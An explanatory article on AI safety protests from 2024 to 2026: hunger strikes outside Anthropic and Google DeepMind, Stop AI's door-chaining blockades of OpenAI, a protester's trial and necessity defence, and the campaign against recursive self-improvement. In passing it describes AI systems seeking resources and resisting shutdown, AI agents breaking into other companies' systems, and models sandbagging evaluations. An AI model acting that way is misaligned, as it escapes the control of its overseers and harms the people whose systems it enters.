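# Hunger strikes, blockades and the AI safety movement's debate over drastic protest

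## The December 2026 report and the movement it describes

The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, campaigners and donors who want to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophe, including human extinction. For most of its history, its members have worked out of public view in research groups, think tanks, government offices and the AI companies themselves. Since 2024, a few have taken up older methods of protest, blocking company entrances, chaining doors shut and going on hunger strike. Members disagree about whether others should join them.

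Brandon Pho took up that disagreement in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, which the San Francisco news site Mission Local published on 2 December 2026. The article opens with Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside the headquarters of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Pho examines a gap between the urgency of advocates in a movement about the apocalypse and their openness to drastic measures.

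People inside the movement have noticed the same thing. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why millions of people are not in the streets if AI is so dangerous. Someone can fully believe in the danger and still expect a blockade to do harm, or think that a job in government would do more good, so the lack of mass protest is, on its own, weak evidence for a sceptic's claim that people do not really believe it.

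### Why members of the movement fear extinction

The fear starts with how companies build these systems. Engineers train an AI model on data and reward it for good results rather than writing its goals line by line, and they have no dependable way to check what goals it has learned. If a system far more capable than people ended up with an aim that differed from theirs, it would have reason to seek money, computing power and a guarantee that nobody will switch it off, because these would help it with almost any aim. It would also have reason to resist anyone in the way. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Farahn Morgan (2026), writing for the magazine UnHerd, retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's illustration, in which a powerful AI is told to make as many paperclips as possible and eliminates human beings in the process. The AI would not have to be malicious, or even conscious,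 to do this.

Others worry more about people using AI to wage war, spread disease or sabotage economies. Experts disagree about how likely these outcomes are. Some put the odds very high, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about the problem for decades. He thinks building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth.

The argument spread beyond specialists in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed the appeal. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to warn about the technology. Weeks later, as Morgan recounts, the chief executives of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI ranked the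 risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they continued building it. This explains much of the protesters' anger. It also gives them their best material, because they can quote the people they are protesting against.

### How recursive self-improvement became the demand

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems building more capable AI systems, which then do the same. In 1965, the mathematician Irving John Good imagined this leading to an "intelligence explosion", and the idea stayed speculative for decades.

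Recursive self-improvement (RSI) became ordinary technology news in June 2026, after Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. The company wrote that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that its engineers now shipped on average eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude was writing 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview release of the programming tool Claude Code. Volume of code is a weak measure of research progress, since a laboratory can write far more software without having better ideas. The article also traces the phrase's sudden spread on social media to Anthropic's publication. Anthropic added that full RSI had not arrived and was not inevitable, but that it might raise the risk of humans losing control.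 Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that the company also wanted AI developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors.

Campaigners took a stronger position. On 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from three AI governance organisations, urged governments to limit RSI. Four days later Mark Brakel (2026), who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, called for immediate limits in *We must pressure AI companies*, a response to a joint statement by heads of state on the control of frontier AI models. Campaigners were therefore already demanding limits a month before Anthropic showed its prospectus to investors.

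The campaign Ban RSI organised street protests over the issue. Its organisers give two reasons for singling out recursive self-improvement (RSI). The first is that nobody yet knows how to steer AI reliably, and RSI would make AI more powerful faster than anyone could fix that. As evidence, they point to AI agents that have already broken into other companies' systems. The second is that, in the worst case, AI systems would run their own development and no human would understand what was happening.

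They want large AI companies not to use any AI more powerful than today's to help with AI research, ideally under an international treaty. Companies would build safeguards into stronger models so that even their own staff could not use them for AI research, much as existing safeguards block help with hacking, and testers would try to break the new safeguards. Research that makes AI safer without making it more powerful could continue. AI progress would continue at its present brisk pace but stop getting faster.

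The ban appeals partly because people who want very different things can accept it. Ban RSI's organisers would prefer a full, coordinated pause and describe the ban as a bare minimum. They say they are asking companies only for a public plan to refrain from RSI and for steps that others can verify, not for a unilateral pause. Applying the ban is difficult because someone has to measure whether a model is "more powerful than today's", and the organisers themselves acknowledge that companies might sandbag, making a model score below its real ability. Someone also has to separate safety research from research that improves capabilities, and the same experiment can serve both.

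The phrase causes confusion because people use it for two different things. Anthropic reserves it for the end state, in which a system designs and develops its successor with no human help. Ban RSI uses it for AI doing the work of building more powerful AI, which is partly happening now. Anthropic can therefore write that it has not reached RSI while a protester outside its offices demands that it stop doing RSI, without either being wrong about the facts.

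### Anthropic's prospectus and its stock market listing

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires filing a prospectus that tells investors the risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the first version, of 26 October, included the possibility that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the company had played the danger down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he read "closing the loop", Anthropic's phrase for recursive self-improvement (RSI), as the core of the business plan, because the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it.

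The passage that protesters seized on came in an amendment of 10 November, in which Anthropic stated that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that automates AI research. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) described this as Anthropic's technology passing a threshold that calls for precautions against recursive self-improvement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which compared successive versions of the filing, quoted the new sentence, whose wording was narrower. Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

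Under the policy, a company can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic does not think it is close to having. The second is to observe, or expect, AI capabilities improving at double speed, defined as two years of progress at the baseline pace in one year. In this second case, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

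In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had access to the unredacted figures, calculated a factor of 1.97 from them. It considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR published its review on 5 November. The same day, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an independent monitor's finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. The forecasts behind the November determination are harder to judge because Anthropic has kept some of them confidential.

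Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans include recording critical development activity, using AI to watch for misconduct by staff and AI systems, security research, and systematic tests of whether models behave as intended. These measures govern the use of AI in research but do not stop it. The policy recommends more demanding steps for the industry as a whole, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own. To a protester, the filing reads as an admission that a warning threshold has been crossed and a decision to continue anyway. Anthropic's defenders can answer that the company deliberately set the threshold early and reported crossing it nine days before a share sale, against its commercial interest.

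That sale was the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.34 billion, and listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News's *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reported that the price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The shares closed 17 percent higher that day.

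The listing gave campaigners a date to organise around and a crowd of reporters. The day before, the Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). On the day, around a hundred people stood in the rain outside the San Francisco headquarters, and police arrested some of them. Ban RSI's organisers wrote that it would be a shame if public discussion focused on Anthropic's profitability rather than the danger. They have called their next rally for 7 December at the California State Capitol in Sacramento.

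### The groups and where they came from

Many members of the movement come from two overlapping communities. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Rationalists, who gather around the web forum LessWrong, study how to reason well and were discussing extinction from AI long before ChatGPT. Both have usually preferred safety research at frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable models), government posts and think-tank lobbying, which Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game". Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, found that most of this advocacy was slow, led by experts and cut off from the wider public. Morgan adds that people were also cautious because they worried their strange-sounding message would not be taken seriously.

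Some of that reluctance has gone. Raemon, a longstanding LessWrong writer, announced in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* (2026) that he would join the lawful rally. He credited Anthropic's chief executive with real convictions and did not rule out that the company's strategy could work, but he thought its leaders were badly overconfident about managing RSI safely.

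PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to obey the law, which rules out blockades. Guido Reichstadter, who had taken part in climate and abortion-rights protests, met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI. Both wanted to use tactics it did not allow, so in 2024 they helped to found a breakaway group, Stop AI. It seeks a permanent and binding international ban on AI that matches or surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. Its members have blocked office entrances and chained doors shut, and they defend openly breaking the law as long as nobody uses violence.

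Stop AI also draws people with little background in AI safety. Wynd Kaufmyn, a member of its leadership council, met the founders at a pro-Palestine protest and told Morgan that the root of the problem is corporations running the world. Members elected Matthew Hall leader in the autumn of 2025, and under him the group began to talk about jobs, surveillance and weapons as well as extinction. Reichstadter had already left amid internal disputes.

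Ban RSI has the narrowest aim of the three and the most conventional methods. It invites people to rallies and wants legislation or a treaty. In its public materials, the campaign does not ask anyone to break the law.

### From petition to blockade

The mildest tactic is the petition. Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) seeks a million signatures to deliver to lawmakers, regulators and technology executives. Open letters, lawful rallies and pickets require a little more of people. *Why aren't we engaging in direct action*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, adds walk-outs by AI developers, slow marches, roadblocks, office occupations and performative vandalism, most of them taken from the British climate movement.

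Civil disobedience is openly breaking a law, without violence, to protest a policy or practice. Direct action is protest that physically interferes with the activity it opposes. A hunger strike is a public refusal of food, for a set time or until someone meets a demand. A person who sits in a company's doorway and ignores a police order to move is engaging in both civil disobedience and direct action. A hunger striker on the pavement may be doing neither, since fasting in public is generally legal and doesn't stop anyone from getting to work, but the protest is drastic because of the risk to the striker. Hunger strikes, blockades and occupations make up drastic nonviolent action.

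Sources differ on borderline cases. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* counts as direct action anything that targets the centres, groups or property causing harm, including politically motivated hacking, so the status of property damage is disputed. Violence against people clearly falls outside both civil disobedience and drastic nonviolent action, and the organised groups reject it.

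Stop AI had to apply that rule to one of its own founders. In November 2025 Kirchner struck Hall several times, angry about a softer message and about being refused access to the group's funds. According to Hall, Kirchner also said that nonviolence was over for him. He later apologised, but the group expelled him and publicly restated its commitment to nonviolence. When he disappeared, a member warned police that he might be a danger to AI company staff, and OpenAI locked down its offices, though members said they knew of no specific threat. PauseAI also condemned his actions. Friends told reporters he had been under great strain and feared AI would harm his sister. He was still missing when Morgan wrote in February 2026.

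Opinion on nonviolent tactics falls into three broad camps. Supporters of drastic action think the danger is too close for ordinary politics, and that disruption or personal sacrifice can force the public and the companies to face it. Supporters of lawful mass campaigning also want public pressure, but expect lawbreaking to drive away the broad support the movement needs. People who favour the inside game trust expertise and access more than public pressure, and would rather work within companies, governments and think tanks to win safer practices and better laws.

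## Hunger strikes over AI, 2025 to 2026

Between September 2025 and December 2026, at least five people went on public hunger strikes against AI development, and one of them, Guido Reichstadter, did so twice. Most sat outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco or Google DeepMind in London. Their demands ranged from one that a single executive could have granted quickly to one that would have required a treaty between governments.

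### Reichstadter outside Anthropic

Reichstadter, the Stop AI co-founder, was 45 and had put a 20-year career in the Florida jewellery trade on hold to campaign. In April 2022 he had fasted for 14 days to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. He stopped eating after dinner on 31 August 2025, and the next day he set up a folding chair and a signboard outside Anthropic's headquarters on Howard Street. He took water, vitamins and electrolytes, but no calories.

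Reichstadter left a letter for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with the security guard in the lobby. The San Francisco Standard dates this to the first day of the strike, while *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025) gives 2 September. The letter asked Amodei to stop developing the technology and to do everything in his power to stop the global race. If Amodei would not, Reichstadter wanted him to explain in person why he had the right to put society in danger. Reichstadter also wanted Anthropic to spend its resources on getting an international agreement, since he thought only an accord between the world's superpowers could prohibit advanced AI.

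Reichstadter had a fallback demand that would let him stop fasting even if Amodei disagreed with him. Wilkins quotes him in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*: "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation." Reichstadter told reporters he would continue indefinitely until Amodei agreed to meet him.

Reichstadter wanted to reach Anthropic's staff as well as Amodei. In the statement that launched the strike, he addressed the company's management, directors and employees, and called on everyone who understood the danger to speak up. On a video call with a fellow striker, he retold the biblical story of Sodom, in which Abraham bargains with God to spare the city if ten righteous people live there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. A fast on the pavement suits an appeal to staff because they have to walk past it every day.

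On the eighth day he was sitting hunched on the seat of a wheeled walker, drinking water that a construction worker from Anthropic's building had given him, according to Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week*. A day later he told Wilkins he was "holding up okay".

Anthropic had not responded publicly about two weeks into the strike. Davis (2026) recalls in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that Reichstadter ended it after 30 days, and does not mention a meeting with Amodei.

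### Trazzi and Sheremet outside Google DeepMind

Within days of Reichstadter's announcement, two more men began fasting outside Google DeepMind's offices near King's Cross in London. Michaël Trazzi was a former AI safety researcher, and Denys Sheremet had flown in from Amsterdam to join him. Reichstadter told Wilkins that nobody had coordinated the London protest with his, though Trazzi said he was there to support Reichstadter's protest and doubted he would have begun his own without it.

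Their request was more modest than Reichstadter's. They asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to state publicly that the company would stop developing frontier AI models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi thought this reasonable, given Hassabis's earlier public statements on AI safety.

About a week in, Trazzi fainted. Two doctors advised him to stop, and he did. Sheremet carried on. Reichstadter coached him on vitamins and electrolytes by video call from San Francisco. Sheremet had said at the start that he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted, and he stopped after 16 days.

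The pledge they wanted would have required nothing of DeepMind unless every rival joined in. But if each major company made the same promise, the condition in every promise would be met and all of them would have to stop. Mikhail Samin, who argued with Trazzi online during the strike, considered it vanishingly unlikely that all the companies would agree unless the US government told them to. He therefore thought the statement would show where DeepMind stood but commit it to nothing in practice. He suggested asking DeepMind to call on governments to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same. Another participant was sceptical of hunger strikes but thought Trazzi had chosen cleverly, because DeepMind could agree without much harm to itself and its agreement would be a large publicity win for people who want a pause.

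Samin was right that a conditional pledge does little by itself, but it does remove one excuse. A company that says it cannot stop alone because its competitors would overtake it cannot use that reason to refuse a promise that binds it only when they stop too. It would still be hard to decide which companies count as major and to check that each has stopped, and the strikers' one-sentence demand did not address either problem.

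Trazzi said that people who encouraged him on the street included employees of Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony. After the strike he released a 22-minute documentary about it. In the post announcing the film, *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, he wrote that DeepMind employees had supported the protest internally, but he named none of them. Private sympathy from staff is plausible, since many people at these companies share some of the fear, but it doesn't mean the company has changed what it does. During the fast, Trazzi had told Samin that he expected it to do more good than harm, and months later he offered the documentary as his answer to whether it had.

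### Reactions and coverage in 2025

Some people who shared Reichstadter's fears were appalled by his fast. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* judged it closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest and reported the post to the moderators. The commenter reasoned that a hunger strike can work by coercing its target or by attracting public attention, but that this one could not coerce its target and would get attention almost entirely from effective altruists and rationalists who already agreed. The commenter added that publicity within those circles might encourage others to harm themselves in the same way. Another commenter did not know whether hunger strikes help but thought effective altruists were far too quick to assume that they don't.

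The commenter's worry about imitation came true within days, when Trazzi and Sheremet started their fasts. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who sat with Reichstadter outside Anthropic, told The San Francisco Standard that she might begin one too. But the prediction about attention was wrong. The three men reached readers well outside their own community without an organisation of any size behind them. Trazzi gave three interviews in a single day early in his fast, and Business Insider had already published two articles. He later listed The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News among the outlets that covered the protest. San Francisco's local press and the Epoch Times, for which Zhou interviewed Reichstadter, covered the American side.

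Some of the coverage did not help their case. In *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*, Wilkins reported Reichstadter's warning sympathetically but added that scholars thought human-level AI was probably decades away, if it ever came. On this view, technology companies talked of a race to build it in order to keep investors, frighten regulators and win defence contracts. A reader who accepted this could admire Reichstadter's courage and still conclude that the companies' marketing had misled him.

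People also disagreed about what the executives' silence showed. One person who had been discussing the strikes with Samin said that when chief executives do not even comment while people starve outside, the public has some evidence that the executives lack empathy. Others in the discussion pointed out that the silence is weak evidence about how carefully the companies manage risk. An executive may also stay silent because meeting one hunger striker would give the next one a reason to start.

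### Reichstadter at City Hall

In September 2026 Reichstadter went on hunger strike again, at San Francisco City Hall, and asked for an emergency order. He was appealing to government instead of a company, much as he had in Miami-Dade four years earlier. The change of target makes sense if the companies are stuck in a race, because a government can bind several competitors at once without waiting for any to volunteer. Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco, but an order from the city would not bind DeepMind in London or any developer in China.

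When another fast began outside Anthropic two months later, Davis and the technology news site TechSpot both cited the 2025 strikes as a precedent and did not mention City Hall.

### Callender outside Anthropic

Elliot Callender started his hunger strike on 23 November 2026, four days after Anthropic listed on the stock market. He had demonstrated outside Anthropic and OpenAI in the months before. His central demand was that Anthropic "stop doing RSI", which one sign at the protest spelled out as "Really Stupid Idea".

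News outlets number the days of this strike differently. Callender's updates counted 23 November as day one, which makes Thanksgiving, 26 November, day four. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) and Ferreira's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (2026) both appeared on day five, but their headlines came from an update Callender gave on day three.

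He published eight conditions and said he would end the strike if any one of them was met. Anthropic could meet two on its own, two required governments to act, and the other four were unrelated to his demands.

| Who could bring it about | Condition |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on every one of its products. |
| Anthropic | Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a bilateral AI treaty. |
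| Governments | Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training. |
| Governments | California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt RSI within the country. |
| Unrelated to any demand | Callender concludes that other work, for example on enhancing human cognition, would be a better use of his time. |
| Unrelated to any demand | Someone comes up with a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions. |
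| Unrelated to any demand | Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours. |
| Unrelated to any demand | Callender's health deteriorates past thresholds that he has set for himself. |

Beyond a heading, Callender wanted Anthropic to explain in the warning why AI systems might seek resources and resist shutdown (instrumental convergence). It also had to state how long researchers have been discussing human extinction and point users to the incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If Anthropic agreed, he planned to go to OpenAI and ask for the same thing.

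Some of the unrelated conditions have practical purposes, though they look eccentric. The decision framework and the research on cognition reflect the view, common among rationalists, that people should keep asking where their time does the most good. Callender's answer at the time was a hunger strike, but he left himself free to change it. The health thresholds guard against the medical dangers of a long fast. He also gave sympathetic Californians a way to help without fasting, which was to phone the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, and ask him to summon lawmakers for a special session about RSI.

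A second protester, Sky Parker, joined on day two for a planned four-day fast. On Thanksgiving, several more people kept Callender company at a table laid with empty plates. He thanked them in that day's update and added that "we still seem to have an opportunity to improve our situation".

Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked for comment. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian-language news item *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), Callender said he had talked with several Anthropic employees and with people he believed to be connected to the investment firm a16z, and that they were sympathetic. InternetUA took this from another website, which was relaying Callender's own account, so it shows at most that the conversations seemed friendly to him.

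Within a week the strike had appeared on several technology news sites and reached readers in Ukraine, but much of this coverage was one outlet repeating another. On 28 November, Callender's sixth day, InternetUA reported that he was on his third. Ferreira quotes Callender telling the public that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go 40 days or more, but InternetUA reported that he wanted to spare the company bad publicity. A hunger strike is good at getting reporters to write that someone fears AI, but much less reliable at getting the reasons across. Davis, for example, described instrumental convergence as the idea that AI can accomplish its goals in unanticipated ways, which leaves out the part about acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown that Callender most wanted people to learn.

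Still, the tone of press coverage had changed since Reichstadter's first fast. TechSpot called worries about RSI understandable and noted that Anthropic itself had warned investors of the outcome that Callender wanted on the label. The comparison is loose because the outlets have different habits. But in 2026 a journalist could check a striker's most alarming claim against the company's prospectus.

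Mission Local sent a photographer on 30 November, day eight of the strike, and Pho reported that Callender was still on strike on 2 December, day ten. A 40-day fast would last until 1 January 2027.

### How the demands compare

Reichstadter's request for a meeting was the easiest demand to grant, because Amodei could have met him without changing anything at Anthropic. That also limited what Reichstadter could gain, since he might have heard only an explanation he had already read in interviews. A refusal arguably helped his cause more than a short, polite meeting would have, because it let him say that the head of a company that admits to endangering people would not meet one of them.

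DeepMind could have agreed to the conditional pledge almost as easily, and campaigners could then have used it to ask the next company for a matching promise.

Callender's product warning is the most carefully aimed of the three. Anthropic could add one without slowing its research or waiting for its rivals, and it had already given prospective shareholders a similar warning. Callender was in effect asking it to warn its customers too, who number about 250 million according to InternetUA. But a prospectus lists dangers that may be remote, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, while a notice headed "AI might kill everyone" on every product would show every user one danger each time they used it. The notice would probably also send some users to a competitor without one. Callender's plan to move on to OpenAI partly answers that objection, although Anthropic would still have to go first.

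All of the strikers ultimately wanted a halt, the demand that a fast is least able to win. Anthropic was worth $183 billion when Reichstadter sat outside its offices and $1.5 trillion at its listing, so stopping had become far more costly in the 14 months between the two strikes. Callender also wanted Anthropic to put money into lobbying, including 80 percent of what it had just raised from investors, or about $65 billion. Anthropic's decision at the end of November to delay training its next model fell well short of his condition, because its research continued. He can hardly have expected the company to accept those terms, but listing them beside the warning made the warning look moderate.

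The strikers also differed in how firmly they tied their fasts to an answer. Reichstadter promised to continue until Amodei met him, which put the most pressure on Anthropic but meant that stopping without a meeting would look like a defeat. Sheremet set a limit of three weeks and Parker one of four days, so both could do what they had announced without winning anything. Callender can stop whenever he decides his time is better spent elsewhere, which makes his strike safer than Reichstadter's but lets Anthropic wait for him to stop.

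## Blockades, occupations, arrests and a jail sentence

Fasting on a public pavement is generally legal, so the hunger strikers faced little risk of arrest. Members of Stop AI chose to break the law, and in August 2026 one of them, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, went to jail for it. She and her fellow defendants had wanted a trial because they hoped to argue to a jury that AI could cause human extinction.

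### Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI

Stop AI's founders were at least partly forced out of PauseAI. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) quotes Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI in the United States: "I kicked them out." The quarrel was over lawbreaking, and Guido Reichstadter had by then been breaking the law in protests for years. In 2022, he chained himself to a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington, D.C., to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

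The group repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices between October 2024 and February 2025, continuing even while some members were facing charges. Kaufmyn was jailed for the protest on 22 February 2025. According to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, Sam Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they were going to lock the company's doors and invited onlookers to join. Reichstadter told the crowd that they had "the right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. He then locked a steel chain through the front door's handles and sat down in front with Kaufmyn and others.

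OpenAI called 911. According to the prosecution's account in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors* (2026), officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused. Police detained and cited several of them and cut the chain.

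It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so the chain can have held up little or no work. Kirchner had said they would put their bodies on the line to try to prevent OpenAI from building artificial general intelligence. Nine months later, Reichstadter said the blockades had drawn attention around the world. That is a more realistic account of what a small blockade can do, though it later made the legal case harder.

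### The charges and the three defendants

Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Kirchner with misdemeanours. All three readily admitted to KQED that they had obstructed OpenAI's business. Stop AI said a jury of ordinary people would be asked about the extinction threat from AI for the first time in history.

The defendants also wanted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify. In November 2025 a member of their defence team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, which made national news. Altman's lawyers fought the subpoena and the court quashed it in December, so the jury would not hear him questioned about his remark that the worst outcome of AI is "lights out for all of us". Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue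 the subpoena when her trial opened in 2026.

By then she was the only one of the three on trial. Kirchner was still missing, and a judge had issued a warrant for his arrest after he failed to appear at a hearing on 21 November. When asked about him before the trial, Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera and pleaded with him to get in touch.

Reichstadter returned to OpenAI's headquarters on 4 December, the day before the trial was due to start, although a judge had barred him from the premises. Police booked him into the county jail, where he was still being held without bond the next day. The trial was postponed to late January. He was free again when Kaufmyn's trial opened, and spoke beside her on the steps of City Hall. He said there that he had ended his fast outside Anthropic, without a reply from Amodei, because his "body was beginning to shut down".

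Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* described Kaufmyn as the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. This suggests the charges against the two men had not reached a jury when she was sentenced.

She faced four counts, and the jury convicted her on all of them.

| Offence | California Penal Code | What the law forbids | Outcome |
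|---|---|---|---|
| Interfering with a business | 602.1(a) | Obstructing people who are trying to do business, then refusing to leave when asked | Guilty; the judge then dismissed the count |
| Trespassing with intent to interfere with a business | 602(k) | Entering land in order to obstruct the lawful business carried on there | Guilty |
| Unlawful assembly | 407 | Gathering with others to do something unlawful | Guilty |
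| Refusal to disperse | 409 | Staying at a riot or an unlawful assembly after an order to leave | Guilty |

News reports give her either three convictions or four, depending on whether they include the first count. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, told Gazetteer SF that Judge Michael Begert dismissed that count "because of first amendment issues". The statute exempts people engaged in constitutionally protected activity, which may be why this count was more vulnerable than the others. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) lists only the remaining three, which fits Mishaan's account. Prosecutors called the last offence refusal to disperse "at a riot", which sounds worse than it was. The same section also covers a peaceful unlawful assembly, and prosecutors themselves described people sitting in front of a door that morning.

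### The necessity defence

Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity, the legal claim that breaking a law was justified because it was needed to prevent a greater and imminent harm. The usual example is someone who smashes a car window to rescue a child from the heat. The defendant admits the act and asks the jury to excuse it, which suited protesters who had never denied what they did.

In California, the defendant has to prove the defence, though only to the standard of "more likely than not". She must show that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm to herself or someone else, that she had no adequate legal alternative, and that she did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid. She must also show that she believed the act was necessary, that a reasonable person in her position would have believed it too, and that she did not substantially contribute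 to the emergency.

Kaufmyn can easily show some of this. She did nothing to create the danger from AI, and her willingness to go to jail makes her sincerity hard to doubt. She could also cite respectable support for her belief that the danger is real. Stop AI's members often cite Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 20 percent. Chaining the door of a closed office is a small harm compared with extinction, although it could trap anyone still inside.

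The emergency is much harder to prove. Kaufmyn said in November 2025 that there was a credible risk of human extinction "within the next one to three years". That is soon, but far less immediate than the danger to a child in a hot car. Her best reply is that an emergency should depend on when the last chance to prevent the harm passes, which may be well before the harm itself. Reichstadter made roughly this point online the day before his December arrest, writing that nobody knew which day would be the last before the opportunity was lost. If AI systems do escape human control, it will be too late to blockade a building. But on this reasoning every day counts as an emergency until the danger is over, so the requirement no longer rules anything out. A court that accepted it for AI would struggle to refuse it to people who fear nuclear war or climate change.

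Kaufmyn also had legal alternatives, including one the police offered her a few feet away. A defendant can argue that lawful methods were not "adequate" because they were too slow or had already failed, and PauseAI's petitions and permitted rallies had not stopped anyone from training a model. Still, a jury could reasonably ask whether Stop AI had exhausted such methods in its first year or so. After the trial, Kaufmyn said the group was turning from company executives to the city's legislators because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". That change of strategy is sensible, but appealing to legislators was also a lawful option for her in 2025.

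The defence is weakest on whether the act could avert the harm. Breaking the window gets the child out of the car, but chaining one entrance of one company on a Saturday does not stop AI development there or at its rivals. A blockade could help only indirectly, if it drew attention, voters then pressed legislators, and legislators acted. Each of those steps depends on other people's free decisions, so the blockade looks more like unusually forceful persuasion than a rescue. Repeated mass blockades on working days might do better on this point but would do worse on the comparison of harms.

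Other activists have run into the same difficulty. Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, a law firm's commentary, describes a ruling that still left trespassers a narrower defence. The court held that the defendant should have been allowed to argue mistake of law, on the grounds that he wrongly believed necessity was a valid defence. Such a mistake can negate the specific intent that some crimes require. One of those crimes, trespass with intent to interfere with a business, was at issue in that case, and Kaufmyn was also convicted of it. The belief has to be held in good faith, and the animal-rights defendant had obtained opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor that his plan was lawful. Reichstadter's speech about a right of necessity is some evidence that the Stop AI protesters believed they had one, but it is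 much weaker evidence than a lawyer's opinion. The argument also would not obviously help against a charge of refusing to disperse.

### What the jury heard and decided

A jury can acquit on grounds of necessity only if the judge allows the defence. Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days with that defence and less without it. The court let the jury hear from the people who had chained the door and from Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the best-known AI researchers to have warned about the technology.

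A jury may hear evidence of necessity and still not be allowed to acquit because of it. In 2016, five climate protesters who had blocked an oil train in Everett, Washington, were allowed to present such evidence, but the judge then did not let the jury apply the defence (Sightline, 2019). Russell's testimony therefore does not establish whether Kaufmyn's jury could consider necessity. If the judge instructed the jurors on the defence, they found that she had not proved at least one part of it. If he did not, they had little choice but to convict, because she admitted the facts. The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) took the first view, reporting that the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law.

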